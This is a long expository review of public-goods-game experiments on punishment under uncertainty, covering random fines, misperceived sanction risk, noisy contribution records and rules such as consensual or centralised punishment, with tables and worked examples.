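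Drivers who already knew the risk and kept it in mind should have learned nothing from a ticket. The large response suggests that many ticketed drivers had underestimated the chance of getting one or had given it little thought. But as in D'Antoni's model, people who underestimate the risk are more likely to break the rule and get caught, so the records don't show that drivers in general underestimate it.

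Kasper and Rablen (2022), in *Tax Compliance After An Audit*, note that field studies typically find that people comply more after an audit, while laboratory experiments often find that they comply less. In their own experiment, when the choice of whom to audit didn't depend on people's behavior, those who had just been audited thought another audit was less likely. This is called the bomb-crater effect, after the idea that soldiers shelter in fresh craters because they believe a second shell won't land in the same place.

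Whether a sanction should change a person's estimate of the chance of being sanctioned depends on what they knew before. Suppose a player thinks this chance is equally likely to be 5 or 40 percent, so their estimate is the average, 22.5 percent. A sanction is eight times as likely if the chance is 40 percent, so after receiving one, the player should raise the estimate to 36 percent. In the token game, this increase is enough to turn a free-rider into a contributor. After a round without a sanction, the estimate should instead fall from 22.5 to about 19 percent.

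If the player instead knows that the chance is 20 percent in every round, one sanction provides no new information about it, so lowering the estimate is a mistake.

This difference may partly explain why speeding tickets and experimental audits have opposite effects. A driver who gets a ticket learns that a camera works and will probably still be there tomorrow. A participant who has been randomly audited learns nothing about the next audit, but may feel that their turn has passed. Kasper and Rablen conclude that the effect of an audit depends partly on how much people can learn and how they misperceive the risk. They also tested a rule that let taxpayers learn how to reduce their own chance of an audit.

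Punishment in a public-goods game is closer to that second rule, because players can avoid it by contributing. A free-rider who pays a fine learns that someone in the group is willing to punish, and that person will probably be there in the next round. A single fine could therefore raise everyone's estimate of the chance of punishment if the same four players stay together, but it is much weaker evidence about the next round if the groups change every time.

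People can also learn from what happens to others. Meier (2025), in *Analyzing Institutional Uncertainty in the Context of a Simple Audit Scheme*, simulates taxpayers who try to work out which returns the tax authority will audit. The authority uses a cutoff that changes over time, and news of audits spreads through a network of acquaintances. Greater uncertainty could reduce the average amount each person evaded. Because the taxpayers are simulated, this result shows only what could happen under the model's rules.

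### A direct test

None of these experiments varies only the scatter of beliefs about punishment in a public-goods game, and there still seems to be no direct test. Baker and colleagues had no public good and didn't measure beliefs. Salmon and Shniderman varied how much people knew about the odds, which can change their caution and average estimates as well as the scatter. Speeding tickets change people's beliefs but also cost them money, so either could explain a change in behavior.

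Researchers could run such a test without deceiving anyone. They could use the token game and have an outside authority impose a 40-token sanction with a fixed probability. They would tell some players the exact probability and show each of the others what happened to five free-riders, picked at random from a large record of earlier rounds with the same probability. The share of free-riders punished would vary between these samples but would match the true probability on average.

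If players assumed that the chance of punishment equaled the rate in their samples, those who saw at least two sanctions would estimate it at 0.40 or more and contribute.

| True chance | Players who know it | Players who each see five cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% contribute | 26% contribute |
| 0.40 | 100% contribute | 66% contribute |

Real players would probably realize that five cases aren't much to go on, and some would dislike the vagueness itself. The researchers would therefore need to ask all players what they thought the chance of punishment was and how sure they were. If contributions rose at a true chance of 0.20 and fell at 0.40, that would suggest scattered beliefs. If they rose at 0.20 but didn't fall at 0.40, caution would be a more likely explanation.

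In a further version, all four players in a group could see the same five cases. The average share of contributors across many groups should be about the same as with separate samples, but players within a group would tend to make the same choice. This would matter if players had to do the monitoring themselves. With separate samples, most groups would have a mix of frightened and unconcerned players, so a few could become monitors and make the others' free-riding more costly. Some groups with shared samples would start with many monitors and others with none.

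## What happens when the punishment itself is random?

Suppose players know exactly how an authority sets its fines, but the size of each fine is random. The noise is then in the punishment rather than in how players perceive it. If the average fine stays the same, the effect of this randomness on contributions should depend on how players feel about risk.

### Three attitudes to the same average fine

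In the token game, a player whose three partners all contribute ends up with 32 tokens by contributing too, or 44 by free-riding. A guaranteed fine of 12 tokens for free-riding makes the two payoffs equal. If the authority instead tosses a coin and takes either nothing or 24 tokens, the average fine is still 12, but the free-rider ends up with either 44 tokens or 20.

A player who cares only about average income is still indifferent, but a player who dislikes risk contributes. Suppose this player values a sum of money at its square root, so that each extra token is worth a little less than the one before. The 32 tokens from contributing are then worth 5.66, while the free-rider's gamble is worth 5.55 on average, the same as 30.8 tokens for certain. For this player, the coin toss is therefore as bad as a certain fine of about 13.2 tokens.

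Other people gamble to avoid losses, as Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory predicts. Suppose a player treats the fine as a loss that hurts by the square root of its size. A certain fine of 12 tokens hurts by 3.46. The coin toss hurts by 4.90 half the time, when the fine is 24 tokens, which averages 2.45. A certain fine of only 6 tokens would hurt as much, so this player free-rides.

The same person may be cautious, like the students in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, when thinking about finishing with 20 tokens instead of 44, but may gamble when thinking about losing 24 tokens.

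Menegatti (2023) shows more generally that variable punishment discourages crime among people who dislike risk and encourages it among people who enjoy it. Variability also strengthens the effect of a heavier fine on people whom economists call prudent, for whom the pain of losing one more token grows faster and faster as they get poorer. For the cautious player above, who is prudent, adding a token to a certain fine of 12 lowers satisfaction by 0.089, while adding a token to both outcomes of the coin toss lowers it by 0.095.

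Evidence about real offenders doesn't settle which attitude is more common. According to *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, criminologists have presumed for 250 years that people respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In simple models, this implies that offenders enjoy risk, as Becker thought. But *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* points out that the inference can fail when offenders who get caught also forfeit their gains.

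For example, suppose an offender gains 12 tokens and has a 20 percent chance of losing them along with a further 40. Raising that chance by a tenth, to 22 percent, adds 1.04 tokens to the average loss, but raising the 40-token penalty by a tenth, to 44, adds only 0.80. An offender who is neutral toward risk would therefore respond more to the higher chance of punishment than to the larger penalty.

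### Random fines in a repeated game

Salahshour and colleagues tested random fines on 320 people from 41 countries, who played online in 80 groups of four. In each round, a player received 10 money units and chose how many to pay into a project that doubled the total and divided it equally. Each unit paid in returned half a unit to every member, so a player who withheld all 10 earned 5 units more than by paying them in. The game had 20 rounds after two practice rounds, but the researchers didn't tell the players how long it would last. The order of the players on the screen changed every round, which made it hard to track who had done what.

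After seeing the contributions, each player could spend up to 10 units punishing any other player. In the control version, each unit spent took 3 units from the target. In the other versions, the computer multiplied each payment by a random number that averaged 3.

| Loss to the target per unit spent | Groups | Players who contributed 8 or more of their 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 21 | 62% |
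| Between 2 and 4 | 20 | 35% |
| Between 1 and 5 | 20 | 43% |
| Between 0 and 6 | 19 | 31% |

Most of the decline appeared with the narrowest range of fines, and more players contributed heavily with the middle range than with the narrowest. These percentages have standard errors of about 5 points, so the decline could be gradual or a single drop as soon as fines become random. Many players settled on 5 or 6 units, which Salahshour and colleagues describe as hedging, and few reacted by giving nothing.

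Average earnings per round fell from 10.1 units in the control version, where fines were fixed, to 5.6 with the widest range of random fines. If no one contributes or punishes, each player earns 10 units. The cost of punishment therefore used up nearly all the gains from cooperation even with fixed fines, and with the most random fines, players would have earned much more if no one had contributed or punished.

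The published figures show that about three quarters of the lost earnings came from extra punishment and the rest from lower contributions. On the fitted line, average contributions fall from 7.71 units in the control version to 6.55 with the widest range. Because the project doubles contributions, each missing unit costs the group a net one unit, for a loss of 1.16 per player. Average spending on punishment rose from 1.95 to 2.8 units. Each unit spent destroys four units on average, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the extra spending cost another 3.4 units per player.

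### Why risk attitudes are a weak explanation

Salahshour and colleagues suggest that contributions fell partly because people take risks when they face a loss. But this effect should be small, especially with the narrowest range of fines.

Suppose a punisher spends 2 units, so the fine averages 6. A player who feels a loss as its square root would find a random fine between 4 and 8 as bad as a fixed fine of 5.94, which is about 1 percent below the average. A random fine between 0 and 12 would be as bad as a fixed fine of 5.33, which is 11 percent below. The share of players who contributed heavily fell by 27 percentage points in the first case and 31 in the second. A 1 percent change could have such a large effect only if many players had been almost exactly at their break-even point.

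Random fines may also have caused perception noise. Players saw how much punishment others received, so someone who first saw a unit of punishment cost its target 1 might have expected milder fines than someone who first saw it cost 5. Salahshour and colleagues don't report what players expected to lose, so we can't tell how much their estimates differed.

### The punishers also reacted

The average multiplier stayed at 3, but players chose how much to spend on punishment and whom to punish. The chance that a player punished at least one other person rose from 35 percent with fixed fines to 53 percent with the widest range. Spending on antisocial punishment, which targets someone who contributed more than the punisher, rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units. This increase accounts for about 60 percent of the overall rise in spending on punishment. Players less often punished people who had contributed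 at least 8 units less than they had.

These changes could discourage contributions even among players who don't mind risk. Such players gain from contributing only if it reduces their average loss to punishment by more than it costs. Suppose contributing costs 5 units, and a free-rider loses 8 units to punishment on average while a contributor loses 1. Contributing then saves 7 units, which is more than it costs. If the free-rider's average loss falls to 7 and the contributor's rises to 3, contributing saves only 4 units, which is less than it costs. The incentive to contribute can therefore disappear even though each unit of punishment is as powerful on average as before.

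Salahshour and colleagues suggest that random fines provoke antisocial punishment because people who feel unfairly treated become angry and spiteful. A player who loses 12 units might blame a vindictive punisher when somebody spent only 2 units and the computer happened to multiply them by 6. Consistent with this, players who were punished more in one round spent more on punishing others in the next, including people who had contributed more than they had. But the experiment didn't measure anger, and Salahshour and colleagues note that they hadn't designed it to find the mechanism.

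### What the regressions can show about cause

To find out how noise lowered contributions, Salahshour and colleagues first numbered the four versions from 0 to 3 in order of increasing noise and fitted a straight line to the groups' average contributions. The average was 0.39 units lower with each step up in noise (p = 0.03), but noise alone explained only about 5 percent of the variation between groups.

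They then controlled for each group's first-round contributions and its spending on prosocial and antisocial punishment. With these controls, the estimated effect of noise shrank to 0.24 units per step and was no longer statistically significant. Each additional unit of antisocial punishment was associated with a 0.90-unit drop in contributions. They concluded that noise reduces contributions by increasing antisocial punishment.

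The regression supports this only weakly. The estimated effect of noise shrank by little more than a third, and with a standard error of 0.15, the true remaining effect could be zero or as large as the original estimate. First-round contributions, rather than punishment, may account for some of the shrinkage.

The experimenters decided how random the fines were. If they randomly assigned groups to versions of the game, the difference between versions is good evidence that random fines caused the drop in contributions. But they didn't control the amount of antisocial punishment. The regression therefore can't show whether antisocial punishment discouraged contributors, low contributions worsened the mood and led to more antisocial punishment, or an ill-tempered member caused both the low contributions and the punishment.

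The same analysis of earnings gives a similar result. Each step up in noise was associated with a drop of 1.51 units (p = 0.06), which shrank to 0.51 after adjustment for first-round contributions and punishment. The earnings result is less informative because punishment lowers earnings by definition.

A further regression, on 5,995 individual decisions, gives clearer evidence that punishers reacted to noise. Antisocial punishment rose by an estimated 0.46 per step, nine times the standard error. Prosocial punishment rose by only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.05. Salahshour and colleagues call the prosocial result marginally significant, but it would not reach even the 10 percent level in an ordinary two-sided test. The decisions came from only 320 people, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

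The analysis leaves out 16 of the 96 groups that finished the game, because members repeatedly failed to respond. This could have distorted the comparison if random fines made people lose interest. However, the data that Salahshour and colleagues published contain almost the same number of groups for each version.

### Earlier experiments with weak sanctions

Salahshour and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on random punishment. Researchers seem to have concluded from them that random punishment affects neither cooperation nor the willingness to punish, but even fixed sanctions did not increase cooperation in either experiment.

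Walker and Halloran (2004), in *Rewards and Sanctions and the Provision of Public Goods in One-Shot Settings*, studied 48 students at Indiana University. Halloran (2006), in *Essays on Institutions for Facilitating Cooperation in the Provision of Public Goods*, describes the experiment in detail. Each member of a group of four had $10 to keep or contribute, and gained $5 by keeping all of it. Each player then received ten tokens worth 20 cents each to keep or use to punish others. In one version, each token used to punish took 20 cents from the target. In another, it had an even chance of taking 40 cents or nothing, so comparing the two versions tests the effect of enforcement risk.

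Students contributed 53.3 percent of their money when nobody could punish, 52.1 percent when punishment was certain, and 55.6 percent when it was random. None of the differences was statistically significant. Since punishment hadn't increased contributions even when it was certain, there was no increase for random punishment to reverse.

The sanctions were probably too small. Players used about two tokens each, so the average player lost 40 cents to punishment, far less than the $5 gain from free-riding. Even if all three other players had spent every token on one free-rider, that player would have lost only $6 on average. When Halloran doubled the size of the sanction relative to its cost in a later experiment, contributions rose significantly.

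Two features of the 2004 design also limited the effect noise could have. First, each token had its own random draw, so good and bad luck partly canceled out. A player hit by four tokens lost 80 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 40 cents, so the relative spread was half that of a single token. Second, the students made all their contribution decisions before anyone punished, and never saw how others had used their tokens, so they couldn't respond to earlier fines. Players in the 2022 experiment had 20 rounds in which to do so.

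In *Punishment with Uncertain Outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Duersch and Servátka (2009) varied the size of the punishment. Their 184 students played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which resembles a public-goods game for two. Two cooperators earned €5 each and two defectors earned €2 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned €8 and the cooperator got nothing. In one version, players could then pay €1 to take €2 from the other player. In another, the same payment took €1 or €3, depending on a coin toss.

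| Version | Students who cooperated | Students who punished |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 19 of 44 (43%) | none possible |
| Fine of €2 | 23 of 70 (33%) | 1 of 70 |
| Fine of €1 or €3 | 31 of 70 (44%) | 8 of 70 |

The difference in cooperation between fixed and random fines could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The sanction was again too weak to deter a player interested only in money, because defecting against a cooperator gained €3 while the average fine was €2.

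The last column looks less like a null result. If random fines had no effect on punishing, a difference as large as eight students against one would occur only about 3 percent of the time. Two of the eight punished somebody who had cooperated. These numbers are very small, but the difference is in the same direction as the increase in punishment that Salahshour and colleagues found.

Duersch and Servátka mainly wanted to know whether risk-averse people would punish less when the result was uncertain. They had the students make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Most students were risk-averse, but risk aversion didn't predict whether they cooperated or punished. An earlier experiment by Duersch and Servátka, which also included rewards, had found no effect of risk aversion on punishing either (*Do People Punish And Reward Less When The Outcomes Are Risky?*). This is further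 evidence against a simple explanation based on risk attitudes, although choices between lotteries may not predict how people feel about fines.

### When punishment sometimes fails

*Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) used stronger sanctions and repeated play. The experiment put 96 students at the University of Nottingham in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. The game had the same numbers as the token game, and each punishment point took 3 tokens from the target. In every round, a ball drawn from a bingo cage determined whether the group's punishments took effect. The students knew the odds, and Sousa didn't make the punishments larger to offset the lower chance of their taking effect.

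| Chance that punishment takes effect | Average loss per punishment point | Average contribution out of 20 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 tokens | 13.20 | 22.75 |
| 80% | 2.4 tokens | 12.67 | 24.54 |
| 20% | 0.6 tokens | 6.82 | 22.46 |

Punishment could at most reduce a player's income from the contribution stage to zero. A lone free-rider among full contributors had 44 tokens to lose, so a 20 percent chance of punishment meant an average loss of at most 8.8 tokens. Free-riding gained 12 tokens, so no amount of punishment could make contributing pay better on average. That would have required at least a 27 percent chance of punishment taking effect. The bottom row therefore doesn't show that people dislike or enjoy randomness.

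With an 80 percent chance of enforcement, the other players could still make free-riding a losing choice, and contributions were almost as high as with certain enforcement. Players lost an average of 3.11 tokens per round to punishing and being punished, compared with 5.98 when enforcement was certain. Average earnings were therefore highest in this version, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With only eight groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

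In the first round, players assigned fewer punishment points when enforcement was uncertain, even though a punishment that didn't take effect cost them nothing. Sousa suggests that they saw less value in building a reputation for toughness. In later rounds, players who had previously escaped more punishment tended to receive more, as if the others were still angry with them.

When punishment had a 20 percent chance of taking effect, players hardly ever punished people who had contributed more than the others. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, random fines increased antisocial punishment. One possible reason is that the Nottingham students never found out about failed punishments, so most attempts to punish them gave them no reason to retaliate. In the 2022 experiment, random fines were often painful, and with the widest range they could be twice as large as the fixed ones.

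### Choosing the punishers by lot

Chance can also determine who does the punishing. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models a public-goods game in which a lottery selects some of the cooperators in each group to punish. If the group has at least one punisher, every defector pays a fine, and the punishers share a cost equal to the total fines. Defectors escape the fine only when the lottery selects no one. If each cooperator has an even chance of selection, defectors are fined 94 percent of the time in a group with four cooperators and half the time in a group with one.

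Suppose the members of each group come at random from a large population. The average cooperator's lead over the average defector is then

(*r*/*n* − 1) + α × [1 − (1 − *pf*)^(*n*−1)] × (2 − 1/*f*)

Here *n* is the group size, *r* is the multiplier on the group's contributions, α is the fine, *p* is a cooperator's chance of becoming a punisher, and *f* is the share of cooperators in the population. Each contribution is 1 unit. The first term is the net cost of contributing. The square brackets contain the chance that at least one other member is a punisher. The last factor compares the fines that defectors pay with what cooperators spend on imposing them.

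The last factor is zero when half the population cooperates. Every unit of fines costs the punishers a unit, so when cooperators and defectors are equal in number, the average cooperator loses as much as the average defector. Below one half, cooperators lose more. Punishment can therefore help only when cooperators are in the majority. Because contributing also has a cost, the actual threshold is above one half. The table gives this threshold for groups of five, with *r* = 3 and a fine of 1 unit.

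| Chance that a cooperator becomes a punisher | Share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread |
|---|---|
| 10% | cooperation never spreads |
| 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 63% |

In this population, choosing punishers by lot is slightly worse than having every cooperator punish. It also doesn't solve the institution bootstrapping problem, because a population of mostly defectors returns to full defection.

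The result changes when players occupy fixed positions on a grid and interact only with their neighbors. Chen and colleagues ran one set of simulations with *r* = 4 and a fine of 2 units. When every cooperator had to punish, those next to many defectors spent so much on punishment that defectors took over. When each cooperator had a 50 percent chance of having to punish, cooperators took over. Those who did not have to punish in a given round kept more of their earnings, and defectors near them still paid fines.

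Sharing the cost of punishment helped cooperation, and that doesn't require a lottery. In another set of simulations, cooperation also won when cooperators took turns punishing, switching roles after every round. It failed when some cooperators always punished and others never did, because the two types drifted apart on the grid and defectors could then beat each of them separately.

### Replications since 2022

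No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment by Salahshour and colleagues. Their result comes from one set of rules, and the effects of punishment vary greatly with the rules. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) reports on 7,100 people who played under 360 sets of conditions. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. The important conditions included the number of rounds, whether players could see each other's earnings, and whether they could reward each other. Many of these conditions interacted. For example, communication between players changed how much a longer game improved the effect of punishment.

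The harm from random fines could vary just as much. Salahshour and colleagues expect more harm when contributing brings a smaller return or each unit of punishment takes less from its target, but they haven't tested either prediction.

A new experiment could also separate risk attitudes from the behavior of punishers. In some groups, a computer would fine all free-riders automatically, with either fixed or random fines. Nobody could take revenge or punish a contributor, so lower contributions under random fines than under fixed ones would suggest that risk attitudes were the cause. In other groups, players would punish each other but couldn't punish anyone who had contributed more than they had. If random fines lowered contributions when players could punish anyone, but not under this restriction, antisocial punishment would be the likely cause.

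## What happens when punishers cannot see clearly who contributed?

When there are errors in the record of who contributed, players may punish a contributor or let a free-rider off by mistake.

### What wrong records do to incentives

Suppose that anyone whose record shows free-riding loses *s* tokens. A contributor's record wrongly shows free-riding with chance *e*₁, and a free-rider's record wrongly shows a contribution with chance *e*₂. A free-rider then loses *s*(1 − *e*₂) on average, and a contributor loses *s* × *e*₁. Only the difference between the two gives players a reason to contribute:

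Expected sanction added by free-riding = *s*(1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂)

The table applies this to the token game, with a 40-token sanction that players can pay from savings.

| Wrong records | Free-rider's average loss | Contributor's average loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10% of contributors | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 20% of contributors and 20% of free-riders | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 35% of contributors and 35% of free-riders | 26 | 14 | 12 |

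Free-riding gains a player 12 tokens before punishment, so contributing is still much more profitable in the second and third rows. The incentive to contribute disappears only when about a third of all records are wrong.

The two errors weaken the incentive equally but have different effects on the group's earnings. If 30 percent of contributors look like free-riders, free-riding still adds 28 tokens to the expected sanction, so everyone should contribute. But each contributor loses an average of 12 tokens to mistaken punishment and finishes with 20, the same as if nobody had contributed. If 30 percent of free-riders look like contributors instead, the incentive is again 28 tokens, but a group of contributors loses nothing and each member finishes with 32.

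Punishing an innocent person is often called a type I error, and failing to punish a guilty one is called a type II error. Rizzolli and Stanca (2009), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, note that standard theory treats the two as equally harmful to deterrence. They argue that type I errors can do more harm if people dislike risk or losses, or care about fair procedure.

For example, consider a player whose satisfaction is the square root of their earnings, whose partners all contribute, and who faces a 20-token sanction. Contributing earns this player 4 tokens more on average than free-riding, whether 20 percent of contributors are sanctioned by mistake or 20 percent of free-riders escape the sanction. But contributing raises average satisfaction by 0.32 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, because losing 20 tokens reduces satisfaction more for a contributor with 32 tokens than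 for a free-rider with 44.

Even so, errors of 10 or 20 percent shouldn't ruin cooperation if the sanction stays at 40 tokens. In most experiments, however, the players decide how much to punish, and they would have to punish more harshly as records became less accurate. To outweigh a 12-token gain, a sanction must exceed 12 tokens when records are accurate, but 20 tokens when 20 percent of records are wrong in each direction.

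### Contributions hold up better than earnings

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) had 192 people at the University of Bonn play the token game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. Before punishing, each player saw a figure for each other member's contribution. Depending on the version, the figure was correct always, 90 percent of the time or half the time. When it was wrong, it was a random number between 0 and 20. Players received separate figures, so one might see a member's true contribution while another saw the same member as a free-rider.

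The earnings below include 10 tokens that each player received every round and could spend on punishment. Players in a group that neither contributed nor punished would therefore earn 30 tokens each. The last row comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

| Version | Average contribution out of 20 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, always accurate | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| Punishment, 90% accurate | 16.4 | 35.5 |
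| Punishment, 50% accurate | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| No punishment, 50% accurate | 8.8 | 35.3 |
| No punishment, always accurate | 9.2 | 35.5 |

A 10 percent error rate hardly affected contributions, but in the last five rounds, groups with that error rate achieved 44 percent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 69 percent for groups with accurate figures (p = 0.07). With a 50 percent error rate, players contributed slightly more than those who couldn't punish, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). They also earned about 4 tokens less per round than those who couldn't punish (p = 0.007), even though they could have avoided this loss by not punishing.

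Punishment can still preserve the incentive to contribute when half the contribution figures are wrong. Suppose players punish anyone who appears to have given less than 10 tokens. They would punish a full contributor 25 percent of the time and someone who gave nothing 72.5 percent of the time. With a 40-token sanction, a free-rider would lose on average 19 tokens more to punishment than a full contributor, which exceeds the 12 tokens gained by free-riding.

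The bad results could reflect a short game, because punishment is expensive at first and a group needs time to recover the cost. Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012), therefore ran a game of 50 rounds with 339 students in fixed groups of three. Each player contributed either all or none of 20 points, and earned 10 points more by keeping them. Everyone in a group saw the same record of contributions. In the noisy versions, the record showed 10 percent of contributions as no contribution, but it always showed free-riding correctly.

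| Loss to the target per point spent | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, noisy records | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| 3 points | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| 6 points | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

With accurate records, earnings were higher when punishment was stronger. With noisy records, earnings were lowest under ordinary punishment, which raised contributions but cost more than it gained. The gains from strong punishment roughly covered its costs. The evidence that ordinary punishment is worse than none is mixed. The loss is significant at the 5 percent level in a regression, but not in a simpler comparison of group averages (p = 0.32).

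The extra rounds didn't help the noisy groups, whose earnings stabilized in the second half of the game. With accurate records, a group that cooperates fully can stop punishing, and groups that started and finished with full contributions used no punishment. With noisy records, even three people who always contribute will see at least one false report of free-riding in 27 percent of rounds, or about 14 rounds out of 50. They can't tell false reports from true ones, so they must either keep punishing each other or leave some free-riding unpunished.

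### How punishers respond to doubt

Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished at 25.2 percent of opportunities when half the contribution figures they saw were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent when the figures were accurate. Players spent slightly less each time, 1.84 points instead of 2.20. The researchers had expected people to punish less when they might punish the wrong person.

False figures made many contributors look like free-riders. Once Grechenig and colleagues accounted for what players saw, the overall difference in punishment between versions was no longer significant, so the results don't show that doubt itself made people more eager to punish. Players did become less discriminating, though. In the regression, the link between how little someone seemed to give and how much punishment they received was only about a third as strong with 50 percent accuracy as with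 perfect accuracy. Small apparent shortfalls drew more punishment than they did with perfect accuracy, and large ones drew less.

Extra punishment also explains much of the lost income. In the experiment by Ambrus and Greiner, about 70 percent of the drop in earnings under ordinary punishment came from the additional points players spent on punishing and lost to being punished, and the rest came from lower contributions. At 50 percent accuracy in the Bonn experiment, punishment's share was about 40 percent, because contributions fell much further.

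The same Ambrus and Greiner data give no sign that noise lowered contributions by weakening the penalty for free-riding. Under ordinary punishment, free-riders lost about 3.4 points per round more than contributors when records were accurate, and 4.9 points more when records were noisy. Average contributions still fell, though not significantly (p = 0.14). These averages mix very different groups, and someone who free-rides among contributors may lose far more than someone who free-rides among free-riders. Both average penalties were well below the 10 points gained by free-riding, so contributing must have depended partly on something else, such as concern about later rounds.

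Punishers did hold back in an experiment reported in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017). Students in Hangzhou, China, played in groups of five. Free-riding gained 12 tokens, as in the token game, but each punishment point took 4 tokens from its target. In the noisy versions, 10 percent of all records were wrong, with some contributors recorded as free-riders and some free-riders as contributors.

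With accurate records, free-riders lost 11.2 tokens more than contributors, almost enough to cancel the gain from free-riding. With noisy records, the difference was 6.8. If players had responded to noisy records as they did to accurate ones, the difference would have been about 9.0 by the formula. So roughly half of the decline came from errors in the records, and the other half from players responding less strongly to the noisy records.

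Some of these groups had voted for peer punishment, which complicates the comparison. But contributors showed the same hesitation in an earlier phase, when every group had to use it, punishing apparent free-riders almost 40 percent less when records could be wrong. Markussen and colleagues attribute this to scruples. Their model assumes that people dislike being better off than others as well as worse off, so punishing someone who turns out to have contributed is unpleasant for the punisher too.

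It isn't clear why Chinese students hesitated when German students didn't, but the games differed in several ways. In Hangzhou, players could contribute only everything or nothing, so a false report made someone appear to have given nothing. In Bonn, a false report could show any number, and many were only mildly incriminating.

### How people react to wrongful punishment

When records are accurate, free-riders tend to contribute more after being punished, while contributors tend to contribute less. Grechenig and colleagues estimated that each point of punishment raised a below-average contributor's next contribution by 0.72 tokens and lowered anyone else's by 0.47. They found no significant difference in these effects between accurate and noisy records, and concluded that wrongful punishment is just as damaging when people know that mistakes happen.

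The data don't rule out a smaller effect, however. With 50 percent accuracy, the estimated drop was about 0.18 tokens per point, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from 0.47.

Other experiments also suggest that people make allowances. Ambrus and Greiner compared contributors whose public record was correct with those whose record was wrong. They estimate that each point of punishment made contributors with a correct record about 10 percentage points less likely to contribute in the next round, and those with a wrong record about 2 points less likely. Players could see their own record, so contributors with a wrong one knew why the others were angry. Those with a correct record had no such explanation and may have seen the punishment as spite.

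If people mostly forgive honest mistakes, wrongful punishment can't account for all of the decline in cooperation. In the Bonn experiment, players who had given at least the group average cut their next contribution by 1.4 tokens more at 50 percent accuracy than with accurate figures, even after allowing for the punishment they received. False reports of free-riding may have made them unwilling to be the only ones giving, but this can't be the whole explanation either, because the same false reports made almost no difference to contributions when nobody could punish.

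### Requiring punishers to agree

If each punisher sees a separate, imperfect record, a group could avoid many mistakes by punishing only when several members want to punish the same person. In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (2017), Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens tested this idea with 252 participants in Utrecht. Each player kept or contributed 20 points, and free-riders gained 12 points by not contributing. Every punisher paid 2 points to take 6 from the target. In the noisy versions, each player had a 20 percent chance of seeing any other player's choice reversed.

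The table shows what should happen to someone in a group where three of the other five members try to punish every free-rider they see.

| Rule | Chance that a contributor suffers punishment | Chance that a free-rider does | Extra average loss from free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each punisher acts alone | 49% | 99% | 10.8 |
| At least two must agree | 10% | 90% | 12.5 |
| At least three must agree | 1% | 51% | 9.1 |

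Three punishers would impose a loss of 18 points under any of these rules if they had perfect information, but with noise only the rule of two keeps the loss above the 12-point gain. It protects most contributors and leaves few free-riders unpunished, whereas the rule of three leaves about half of them unpunished. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore expected the rule of two to work best.

It didn't. The next table compares each rule with the opening 15 rounds, when nobody could punish.

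| Rule | Change in cooperation, no noise | Change in cooperation, noise | Change in earnings, no noise | Change in earnings, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each punisher acts alone | +42 points | +30 points | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| At least two must agree | +71 points | −3 points | +12.6 | −2.6 |
| At least three must agree | +77 points | +4 points | +16.9 | −1.3 |

Requiring punishers to agree worked extremely well when everyone could see who had contributed, and failed almost completely when they couldn't. The reversal came from people trying to punish less often, and was too large for errors alone to explain. Under both agreement rules, players were about 70 percentage points less likely to punish an apparent free-rider with noise than without it, even though these rules made mistaken punishment much less likely. When punishers acted alone, noise had no clear effect on their willingness to punish.

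Perhaps players stopped trying to punish after their attempts failed. Low cooperation may then have kept the number of willing punishers low. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that free-riders escaped because too few people agreed to punish them, but the experiment doesn't establish why attempts became so rare. The main results also rest on only two sessions for each combination of rule and noise. Groups changed every round within a session, so a bad start in one group could have affected everyone in that session.

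Wrongful punishment doesn't seem to have been the problem. Punished contributors became less likely to contribute when there was no noise, but this effect disappeared with noise, which fits the idea that people forgive mistakes.

In a 2015 working paper that van Miltenburg and colleagues discuss, Ambrus and Greiner reached the opposite conclusion, that majority voting on punishment raised cooperation with and without noise. Their groups had five members and stayed together, only 10 percent of contributions looked like free-riding, and free-riders never looked like contributors. Everyone also saw the same record, which makes it much easier for voters to agree, although a vote can't correct a mistake they all share. A vote can still stop a spiteful member from punishing a contributor whom everyone else wants to leave alone.

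### Leaving punishment to one person or a machine

A group could also give one person the sole power to punish. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) compared this with peer punishment among 240 students, who played 30 rounds in groups of five. Four members of each group could contribute, while the fifth shared in the pot but couldn't pay into it. In some groups the four contributors could punish one another, and in others only the fifth member could punish. Everyone saw the same record of contributions, which was accurate 100, 75 or 50 percent of the time.

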